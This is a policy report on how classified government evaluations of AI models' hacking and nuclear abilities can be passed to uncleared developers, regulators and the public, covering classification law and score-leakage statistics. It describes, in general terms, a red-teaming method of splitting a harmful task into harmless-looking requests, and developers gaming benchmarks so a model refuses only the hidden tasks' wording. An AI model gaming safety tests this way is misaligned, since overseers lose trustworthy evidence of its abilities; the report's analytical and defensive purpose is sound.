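# Passing classified AI evaluation findings to uncleared regulators, developers and the public

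## Why some AI test results are secret, and who needs them

Governments test advanced AI models for abilities that bear on national security, chiefly whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Some of these tests are classified, meaning the government has formally marked the method, the result or both as secret. In June 2026 the United States made a classified test its official way of deciding which models have advanced hacking skills. Most of the engineers who could change such a model are not allowed to read the findings, and neither are most of the officials, customers and voters with a stake in it. A finding can still reach them if someone decides which parts are secret, writes a version without those parts, gets it approved and delivers it, but it can lose detail at each step.

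### Levels, clearance and need to know

*Classified National Security Information* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets out the general US rules on secrecy. President Barack Obama signed it as Executive Order 13526 in December 2009. Information is Confidential if an official could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the expected harm is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The official must have written authority to classify, be able to identify or describe the damage, and place the information in one of eight subject categories. Several of these categories fit AI tests easily, including intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security.

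The government must also own, produce or control the information. A company that tests its own model and finds that the model can write a working attack on a bank's software has therefore not produced classified information under this order, but a government team that finds the same thing with its own tools may have. Different rules cover nuclear weapons information, which the law calls Restricted Data. It is secret by statute from its creation, without any official having to classify it.

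On paper, the 2009 order leans towards openness. Officials may not classify information to hide an error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt that information needs to be secret, they should not classify it, and if they are unsure which level to use, they should choose the lower one. Only authorised holders of the information can use the procedure for challenging a classification they think is improper, so an engineer who has never seen a test result cannot use it.

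A person must meet two conditions to read a classified document. The first is a clearance, an official finding that the person may be trusted with information up to a given level. The second is a need to know, which means that the person needs that particular information for an authorised task. A cleared engineer who designs submarines does not need AI test results for that work and so may not read them, whatever the clearance level. Clearances belong to individuals, so a company with a few cleared employees cannot share a secret finding with its other staff, who may include the people who train the model.

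### The agencies that test

Three US bodies matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cyber agency, has the central role in judging AI models' hacking skills. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He would not name the companies involved. The NSA also uses the models it judges. Defense One cited a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives the NSA a motive for secrecy besides keeping attack methods from criminals, because a detailed account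 of what a model can do would also reveal some of what the NSA can do with it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, tests models for nuclear risks. Its testers have to know what a dangerous answer looks like, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data.

The third body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a civilian center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers use the name CAISI. Control of the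 center has also been shifting. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

CAISI works with the parts of government that do secret work through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They jointly develop test methods and assess risks, so that a civilian centre with good access to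 companies can draw on experts in weapons and intelligence.

Companies take part in the testing through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* (2026). The NIST announcement says that the government may test a model both before and after its release. It also says that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model trained to refuse a request gives little evidence of what it could do if someone got past the refusal. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never seen, according to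 the same announcement. Most importantly for this report, it says the agreements "support testing in classified environments".

NIST said only that the agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) overstated this by reporting that the models will undergo such testing. Results from a classified facility are not always classified, since a team may need the facility because its test questions are secret and still reach a conclusion it can release. NIST listed information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, but published no terms on what a developer receives after a secret test.

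The presidential memorandum behind part of this structure is no longer in force. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek within 120 days the capability to test AI models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. The instruction covered classified and unclassified tests, the use of Restricted Data, and the legal and technical means of moving companies' models to the test facilities. TRAINS grew out of the same memorandum. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance"; Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) identifies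 Memorandum-25 as Biden's. NSPM-11 is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use faster. Its unclassified text has no equivalent of the nuclear testing instruction and does not mention CAISI or TRAINS, though that alone is not evidence that the nuclear tests stopped. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels" for White House review, with publication to follow "where appropriate".

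### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government and private networks, but Section 3 covers AI models themselves.

Under section 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based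 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is equipped to catch a mistake. It proposes as assessors federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", in practice selected organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*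 (2026). David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, wrote that the 30 days were calendar days and that the framework was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

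The 60 days ran out on 1 August. The administration has not published the framework, and Kosiba's remarks later that month did not make clear whether companies had begun to supply models through it. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify.

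### "As appropriate"

Only one clause in the order, in section 3(a), covers telling developers their results. Under that section, the agencies are to develop the benchmark and the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

It is unclear who judges what is appropriate. The next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, took this to cover the sharing of assessments as well, which would let the agency whose methods are at stake decide what is shared. But the phrase refers at least as naturally to the threshold alone. Sharing would then remain a joint task of the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, so the Treasury and CISA, which deal daily with banks and infrastructure companies, would also have a say.

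The clause also has no deadline, although the order sets one for almost every other task. The access period lasts at most 30 days, so an assessment that arrives in the sixth week may describe a model that trusted partners are already using. "Assessments" could mean anything from a one-word finding that a model is or isn't "covered" to a record of each task the model attempted and how it succeeded. A developer that joins the framework can presumably expect the one-word finding, because section 3(b) lets it ask whether its model is covered. Nothing in the order entitles the developer to more, and under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

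The clause also does not waive the ordinary rules of access. If an assessment is classified, an uncleared developer can lawfully receive only a version with the classified parts removed, or nothing.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, stated the developer's complaint in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He meant that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. The label carries no licensing duty, which weakens the complaint, though perhaps not by much. Developers still have good reason to want to know what the government thinks their models can do. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

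### The readers without clearances

The clause mentions developers and researchers, but not regulators, legislators, customers or the public. Yet section 2 of the same order directs CISA to ease access to AI security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organizations rarely have anyone with a clearance. They could end up running a model that the government considers unusually good at hacking without being told why the government thinks so.

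Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects many security professionals at large infrastructure companies to be equally uninformed, and notes that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress. Yet Congress has to decide whether testing should stay voluntary, a question the Congressional Research Service put to it. The staff who prepare such decisions need some idea of what the tests have found.

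These readers need different things. An engineer needs enough detail to reproduce the failure: the request, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, and the step at which a safeguard failed. A bank's regulator needs to know how serious the ability is and whether the banks it supervises are exposed. A hospital needs an instruction, perhaps to install a patch or to keep the model away from certain systems. A plain statement of the danger and of how sure the testers are would give the public much of what it needs. The engineer's version is by far the hardest to release.

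Suppose testers find that a model can take over a common type of industrial controller if the user splits the job into harmless-looking requests in a particular order. The developer needs to know that order so its engineers can train the model to recognise the pattern and then check that the fix works. An attacker could use the same information as instructions. If the testers withhold it and report only that the model has "advanced capability against industrial systems", the attacker learns little, but the developer must search for a fault that the government has already found.

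Disclosure can also make a test less useful. Hickok, a critic of the order, grants that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores are then a poor measure of the model's general ability. But openness lets outsiders find errors and build on results, which is the usual scientific argument for it. Budd made this argument in his letter of 26 June, after reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He cited the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which businesses could use when choosing a supplier.

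The danger of a detail also changes with time. A software flaw is of little use to attackers once most users have installed the patch, and the order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate such repairs. A method for drawing a dangerous ability out of the model stays useful until the developer changes the model, and the developer can do that only if someone tells it what to change.

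## Deciding which parts of a test result are secret

A report on a classified AI test contains separate facts, and US officials can classify some and leave others open. The report usually starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model and for what. It describes the test tasks and how testers drew out the model's abilities, such as by supplying hacking tools or phrasing requests in a particular way. Transcripts record what the model did. The results consist of scores, a threshold for judging them and often a comparison with human experts. The report then gives a conclusion and sometimes proposes a fix.

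A conclusion may be harmless to publish even when the method behind it would help an attacker. Officials therefore have to review each part of the report separately before anyone can write a summary for readers without clearances.

### Original decisions, guides and markings

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the general secrecy order, distinguishes original from derivative classification. Original classification is the first decision that a fact needs protection. The authorised official who makes it must give a short reason that cites at least one of the order's subject categories. Derivative classification reuses that decision. A tester who describes an already secret method in a new report needs no special authority, but must copy the marking and identify its source. The order was still in force in August 2026, when *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification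 Decisions* (2026), a notice by the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), treated it as the basis of the current rules.

Most classification markings in an AI test report are likely to be derivative, because testers write the report and few of them hold original classification authority. Testers must respect the original classification decision even if they think it excessive, though they may challenge it.

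The official who makes the original decision to classify information must also choose a date or event that ends the secrecy. For an AI finding, the event could be the release of a repaired model. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the period is normally ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Ten years is many times the working life of most AI models, so a finding without an earlier date or event may stay secret long after people have stopped using the model.

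Agencies write classification guides to keep derivative decisions consistent. A guide lists the items in a subject and gives the level and duration of secrecy for each. An official who runs the programme, or the agency's senior secrecy official, must approve it personally and in writing. A guide for an AI benchmark might classify the wording of the tasks as Secret until the agency retires them, and list the names of the tested models as unclassified. Unclassified entries are useful because they let a cautious tester release something without asking permission.

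Under Executive Order 13526, agencies must show which portions of a document are classified and at what level. The writer marks the start of each paragraph with letters: U for unclassified, C for Confidential, S for Secret and TS for Top Secret. If only a small part of a document is classified, the writer must, "whenever practicable", move that part into a classified addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible level. An agency that writes a separate unclassified version of a test report therefore follows the ordinary rule.

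The compilation rule complicates this sorting. Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not, and if that connection meets the standards for secrecy. The size of the collection alone is not enough. Suppose an agency publishes the dates on which it tested ten models and, elsewhere, the dates on which it warned water companies about new kinds of attack. Side by side, the two lists might show which model prompted each warning.

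In each of these decisions, the order bars officials from classifying information to hide errors, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of material that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. For example, an agency that discovers that a fifth of its tasks were broken may not classify the scores to conceal this. It may still classify the tasks themselves, which could make the error hard for outsiders to find.

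### Restricted Data and the output of a private model

Executive Order 13526 leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The Energy Department's detailed rules are in title 10, part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

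Part 1045 was in force in August 2026, but its future is less certain than the executive order's. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) lists it among the rules that would get an expiry date. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew a fast-track version of that change, but the ordinary proposal was still pending in July.

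The Energy Department presumes that new information is Restricted Data if it fits the definition, until the director of its Office of Classification decides. The director weighs criteria set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, including how widely known the information is, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about whether to classify the information, the director must not classify it.

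The director also works from a list that presumes detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret, while basic science and general descriptions of production processes are open. The boundary therefore depends largely on the level of detail. Testing an AI model's nuclear knowledge means exploring that boundary, because testers want to know whether the model can get from a general description to a critical step. If it can, its answer is probably Restricted Data, so testers are least able to share the most alarming transcripts.

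The Energy Department may classify even information that a private party generated without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can make this decision, and it must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice need not give any details.

These rules for deciding what is Restricted Data do not mention AI output and are hard to apply to it. Suppose a company's model, trained on public text, gives an ordinary user a correct account of a critical step in enriching uranium. The presumption about new information would make the answer secret as soon as the model produced it, but the rule about private information would seem to require the Secretary's signature first. If government testers obtained the same answer in a national laboratory, they could argue that the government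 had produced it, and someone trained in classification could mark it using an existing guide. The answer could then be clearly secret in the laboratory while its status in the company's logs remained unsettled.

The model might also reproduce information that is already classified, perhaps because its training data included a leaked document. Restricted Data stays classified after a leak. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to such data may not confirm the accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in the "open literature", because confirmation can do further damage. Part 1045 does not define that phrase, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts, but the reason for the rule applies either way. A tester who tells the developer which of its model's answers are correct is giving confirmation that could help someone build a bomb. Returning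 the wrong answers as unclassified and withholding the right ones would have much the same effect.

A model could also output a secret that it was never given. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a classifier mark a document as Restricted Data if two unclassified facts "when combined in a specific way result in a classified statement", and language models are good at combining scattered facts. A separate rule covers compilations, in which the selection, arrangement or completeness of many pieces of information adds enough value to justify secrecy. A document classified as Restricted Data by compilation never carries portion marks, so nobody can simply extract the unclassified paragraphs.

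The definition of classified matter covers anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Read literally, it could include a model that reliably produces Restricted Data when asked. The company's uncleared engineers would then lose access to their own product and be unable to repair it. Officials therefore have a strong practical reason to avoid this reading, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

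### An invented cyber test

In this invented example, a government team gives a company's unreleased model 100 hacking tasks in five groups of 20. A model that completes at least 50 counts as a covered frontier model, and this one completes 60. It completes 18 tasks in group A (taking over industrial controllers), 12 in group B (finding flaws in source code), 10 in group C (writing attacks for known flaws), 11 in group D (stealing and using passwords) and 9 in group E (staying hidden inside a network).

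In the threat scenario, which draws on an intelligence report about a foreign military unit, that unit uses the model to shut down city water supplies. The testers got their result in group A by splitting each task into harmless-looking requests in a particular order. Government specialists attempted the same tasks for comparison. The proposed fix is to train the model to recognise the sequence of requests and refuse to continue.

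An official might mark the report as follows.

| Element | Case for secrecy | Case for openness | Marking in the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | May reveal what spies know about an enemy's plans | Readers need to know which danger the test concerns | General danger: U. Intelligence about the unit: TS |
| Test tasks | Attackers could copy them, and developers could train models on them | Outsiders could spot faulty tasks | Names of the five groups: U. Tasks: S |
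| Method of drawing out the ability | Serves as instructions until the developer changes the model | The developer needs it to reproduce the failure | S |
| Transcripts | Contain the method and working attack code | Show the step at which a safeguard failed | S, except passages with only harmless public information: U |
| Scores | A breakdown shows where the model would help an attacker most | Show how serious the finding is | Total: U. Group A: S. Each other group: U alone, but S if all four appear with the total |
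| Threshold | A developer could tune a model to finish just below it | The total means little without it | U |
| Comparison with experts | Reveals how skilled the government's own hackers are | Shows what the model adds to human ability | S |
| Conclusion | May point to systems that are easy to attack | Everyone who has to act needs it | Model is covered: U. Special strength against controllers: S |
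| Proposed fix | May describe the attack in reverse | Only the developer can carry it out | Advice to strengthen safeguards: U. Sequence of requests: S |

For the intelligence report, the official would cite the executive order's category for intelligence sources and methods. The natural category for the group A score is the one for vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official would mark the other four scores under the compilation rule, because none of them is sensitive alone, but anyone who had all four and the total could find the group A score by subtraction.

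The model completed 18 of the 20 controller tasks and 42 of the other 80. Someone who read only the unclassified portions would learn that it completed 60 tasks, passed a threshold of 50 and is therefore covered. They would probably assume that it completed about 12 tasks in each group.

The company's engineers would start with the same false impression. They might spread their work across all five skills, or focus on flaws in source code because those are easiest to test in-house. To find the real problem, they need the group A score, the method and the transcripts, all of which are at least partly Secret. More careful marking can allow some of the surrounding detail to be shared, but the developer still needs to know about the strong group, which the testers want to hide.

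An official still has some room for judgement, because the executive order's definition of damage takes account of a fact's value, usefulness and origin. If security researchers have already published the trick of splitting a job into harmless-looking requests, describing it in general terms gives an attacker little, though the government's confirmation that it works on this model, against controllers, gives more. The official could therefore mark the general description U and the exact sequence S, so that the developer would at least know what kind of attack to look for.

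Whether to keep the threshold secret is a closer call than the table suggests. Executive Order 14409 describes the government's real benchmarking process as classified, but the passages quoted in Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, do not settle whether the threshold itself must be secret. The think tank IAPS likewise noted that the order leaves open how the government will determine which models qualify. A secret threshold would make it harder for developers to tune their models to a number, but it would also prevent them from knowing whether a covered model had narrowly qualified or far exceeded the threshold.

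### Common mistakes in marking

Complaints about excessive secrecy long predate AI tests. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls overclassification "rampant" and argues that administrations of both parties have exploited it. The Pentagon's deputy head wrote on 5 October 2026 that the department's outdated procedures were producing incorrect classifications and trapping vital data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August had blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification. Neither the memo nor the notice concerns AI tests, but the NSA is part of the same department.

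The directive that implements the executive order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets a report's overall marking by its most secret portion. A common mistake is to treat every portion as if it were classified at that level. In the invented test, the intelligence about the foreign unit means the report's cover is marked Top Secret. A company employee with a Secret clearance could not receive it, even though most of what the employee needs is only Secret. Portion marks let someone remove the intelligence and pass on the rest. Without them, a specialist has to reread the report and decide again how secret each passage is.

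Testers who are unsure how to mark a paragraph also have an incentive to choose the higher classification level, even though Executive Order 13526 requires the lower one. Under the order, officials can face sanctions both for leaking secrets and for knowingly or negligently classifying too much, but a leak is conspicuous and an unnecessary Secret marking usually goes unnoticed.

Nuclear reports are harder to divide. Portion marking is optional for documents containing Restricted Data, except in the title, and each agency sets its own policy. A classifier trained in Restricted Data may remove the secret parts of a report for a restricted audience only if the report has portion marks and came from the classifier's own agency. If the report is meant for public release, the classifier must send it to the Energy Department even if it has portion marks. An agency that skips the marks to save time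 during a test therefore makes it harder to give a less secret version even to other officials.

Starting the test without a classification guide causes inconsistent markings and delays. Two testers may mark the same fact differently, and later writers will copy whichever marking their source uses. If a government tester or contractor without original classification authority produces something that seems to need classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That wait could use up the whole period of early access to a covered model under Executive Order 14409.

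The wait can be longer for nuclear information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a classifier who finds no applicable guide must treat the material as at least Secret Restricted Data and refer it upwards. The director of the Office of Classification then has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance classifies it. If the information is new, the director has 90 days from receipt to report a decision.

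Writing the guide before the test also makes it harder for an agency to choose secrecy rules that suit the result. An agency that decides only afterwards whether scores are secret may be tempted to publish the reassuring ones and classify the embarrassing ones. Nobody can list in advance all the abilities a new model might have. An agency can largely work around this by having the guide cover predictable elements, such as totals, group names and task wording, and by keeping an official with original classification authority on call for surprises.

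Testers may also confuse a company's trade secrets with state secrets. Developers give testers material they would not show a competitor, such as details of an unreleased model or a version without its safeguards. A company can publish its own trade secret or share it with anyone it chooses, but its consent does not release a state secret. Commercial value alone does not justify classification, because the order requires expected damage to national security. A few facts may be both kinds of secret. For example, a design document that shows how to switch off a safeguard could be both if the government controls it, though the order does not define control.

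Suppose a transcript from the invented test quotes the company's confidential description of its safeguards next to the sequence of requests that defeated them. If the tester marks the entire passage Secret, the engineers may get back a report with their own design blacked out, and a regulator with legal power to inspect trade secrets but no clearance cannot read the passage. If the tester marks it all company-confidential, someone may send the attack sequence to the company by ordinary email. The tester has to put the description and the sequence in separate portions, with a commercial marking on the description and an S on the sequence.

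## How much a released score gives away

In the hypothetical test, the official released the total score but kept the score on industrial controllers secret. That score stays secret only if readers cannot calculate it from the released numbers and the developer cannot work it out by having the model tested again.

### Counting the possible answers

One way to measure a release is to count the different answers it could have given. A bit is the amount of information needed to answer one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A release with N possible values carries at most log₂(N) bits. The invented test has 100 tasks in five groups of 20, which gives these limits:

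| Release | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or not covered | 2 | 1 bit |
| Total out of 100 | 101 | about 6.7 bits |
| Five group scores out of 20 | 21⁵, about 4.1 million | about 22 bits |
| Result of every task | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

A release carries less than the maximum information if readers could have guessed the result. If every recent model from a company has passed the threshold, readers learn very little from one more pass.

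Bits are only a rough measure of exposure, because they ignore what the information is about. The scores for groups B to E carry up to 17.6 bits in total, and the official judged each score harmless alone. The most sensitive conclusion in the report, whether the model is unusually strong against industrial controllers, takes only one bit to reveal. In a nuclear test, one bit is enough to confirm that a model's answer about enriching uranium is correct.

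How much a score reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. A list of 100 passes and failures means little to someone who has never seen the tasks, but a former tester who remembered them could use it to pick out the attacks that work.

### Subtraction

If one agency publishes the total of 60 and others publish the scores for groups B to E, which add up to 42, readers can work out group A's secret score of 18. Publishing the total as a percentage would not prevent this, since 60% of 100 tasks is 60.

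Withholding a second score makes group A's score less certain. If the agencies also withhold group E's 9, the published scores add up to 33, so groups A and E must account for the other 27. Neither can exceed 20, so group A's score is between 7 and 20. Rounding the total helps less. A total of "about 60", rounded to the nearest ten, could be from 55 to 64. If the other four scores are published, group A's score must be between 13 and 20, and even 13 is higher than any other group's score.

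Changes to the test can also reveal secrets. If the testers retire one task and the same model's score goes from 60 out of 100 to 59 out of 99, the model probably completed the retired task.

The compilation rule lets an official classify a revealing combination, but the official has to know what other agencies have already released. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA could each give a different reader a figure that is harmless alone. To prevent readers from subtracting one figure from another, the agencies would need a shared record of every figure released about a model, including those sent privately.

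### Why a bare pass can mislead

An agency could avoid these problems by publishing only whether the model is covered, but readers then couldn't tell how uncertain the underlying score is. The score is uncertain because a test contains a small sample of the tasks an attacker might attempt.

The Wilson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives a range of underlying success rates that fit an observed score. For 60 completed tasks out of 100, the 95% interval is about 50–69%. Group B's 12 out of 20 is also 60%, but its interval is about 39–78%. A breakdown by group gives readers more numbers, each much less certain than the total. But Group A's interval, for 18 out of 20, is about 70–97%, and the other groups' combined interval, for 42 out of 80, is about 42–63%. These intervals do not overlap, so the model's strength against controllers is unlikely to be luck.

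A model that scores 50 and one that scores 95 both pass. The first has an interval of about 40–60%, so it could easily fail on a new set of tasks. A model that scores 49 avoids the label, although its interval is about 39–59%. An agency could use a second bit to report whether the result was close to the threshold. Publishing the interval would reveal more, because a reader could work out from 50–69% that the model scored roughly 60 out of 100.

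The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that matter. Specialists choose hacking tasks deliberately, and attackers look for whatever works best, so these intervals probably understate the real uncertainty.

### Repeated submission

A developer that repairs a covered model will want it tested again, and it learns more from each new score. If it submits a version with most knowledge of industrial controllers removed, and the total falls from 60 to 42, it can infer that group A contributed 18, although nobody disclosed that score.

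This would at least direct its engineers to the real fault. But a developer can also use repeated tests to improve its score without making the model safer, partly through luck. A model with a true success rate of 55%, slightly above the threshold, has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 on one test. If the developer submits 20 equally capable versions and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one scores below 50 is about 94%. The real chance would be lower because versions of the same model would tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but the developer could still submit many and release the luckiest.

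Developers have done something similar to get high scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, then published the highest scorer.

The developer can also use each score to tune the model, keeping only the changes that lower the score. After enough rounds, the model might overfit, meaning that it refuses the exact wording in the hidden tasks but still helps an attacker who words the request differently.

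Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that overfitting can take little skill. They studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and receive scores based on hidden answers. In their attack, a team submits lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list does well on the questions used for scoring, but no better than chance on others. Its false advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. Rounding the scores may not prevent this, because for a test of 100 such questions, their mathematical result still applies when each reported score is off by up to ten points.

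### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm, the Ladder, that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. In their competitions, a lower error was better. After a safety repair, a lower number of completed hacking tasks is better, so an agency could apply the same steps:

1. The agency chooses a minimum improvement, here ten points. The first version completes 60 tasks, and the agency reports 60.
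2. The second version completes 55. This is not more than ten points better, so the agency reports 60 again.
3. The third version completes 43. The agency accepts the improvement and reports it to the nearest ten, as 40.
4. The fourth version completes 37, which is too close to 40 to count, so the agency repeats 40.

The developer therefore cannot build up small gains that may be due to luck. It also cannot tell whether a small fix helped, since the fall from 60 to 55 might have reflected a real improvement.

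The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the reported score stays close to the true score of the best version so far, however the developer chooses its submissions. For k submissions and n tasks, the error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. The proof works by bounding the number of bits released. With a ten-point step, the score can improve only about ten times, so a short record can describe everything the developer has learned from the scores. For 1,000 submissions, the proof's bound on this record is about 183 bits, while 1,000 exact totals would take about 6,700.

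The guarantee is of little use for a test with 100 tasks. For ten submissions, the cube-root formula gives an error of about 41 percentage points, before any constant factor. Reducing that to five points would take more than 100,000 tasks. The Ladder can be more accurate in practice than the proof guarantees. When Blum and Hardt ran the random-guess attack against a version that sets its own step size, with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack produced only a small bias. When they applied that version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed.

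The proof assumes that the test items are independent random draws from the same population. Giving each competitor its own Ladder also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer might get around a submission limit by submitting through a subsidiary or business partner.

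The Ladder also reports only the best result so far, which would be a problem for a safety agency. If a fifth version did worse and completed 80 tasks, the agency would still report 40. That suits a competition, which ranks each team by its best entry, but a regulator needs to know about the version people are using. The agency would have to report worse results separately, and those reports would give the developer more information about the test.

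### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of data kept back to check results obtained elsewhere. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a way to use the same holdout many times. Applied to AI testing, it would require one set of tasks that the developer can see and another that stays hidden:

1. The agency measures the model's success rate on both sets.
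2. If the two rates are close, the agency returns the rate on the visible set, which the developer can calculate for itself. The developer learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees. The cut-off for "close" includes some random noise.
3. If the rates differ by more than the cut-off, the agency returns the rate on the hidden set with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
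4. When the budget runs out, the agency stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true rate until the developer has overfitted often enough to use up the budget. If the hidden set is large enough, the developer can ask an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them trigger corrections.

To show the danger of an ordinary holdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, which no method could truly predict more than 50% of the time. They then built a classifier from the variables that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, and its reported accuracy on the hidden examples was over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the same procedure no longer produced this falsely high accuracy.

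Like the Ladder, the reusable holdout assumes that the hidden items are independent random draws. Its formal guarantee requires about a million hidden tasks to answer ten questions within ten points at 95% confidence, with one permitted correction. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in their proof for direct use and chose less demanding ones for their experiment, but a set of 100 tasks would still be very small.

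Giving developers a visible set is awkward when the tasks are classified, but the theorem uses that set only for an estimate, which can come from elsewhere. A company could test its model on its own tasks, predict a success rate of 60%, and ask the agency to confirm or correct the prediction.

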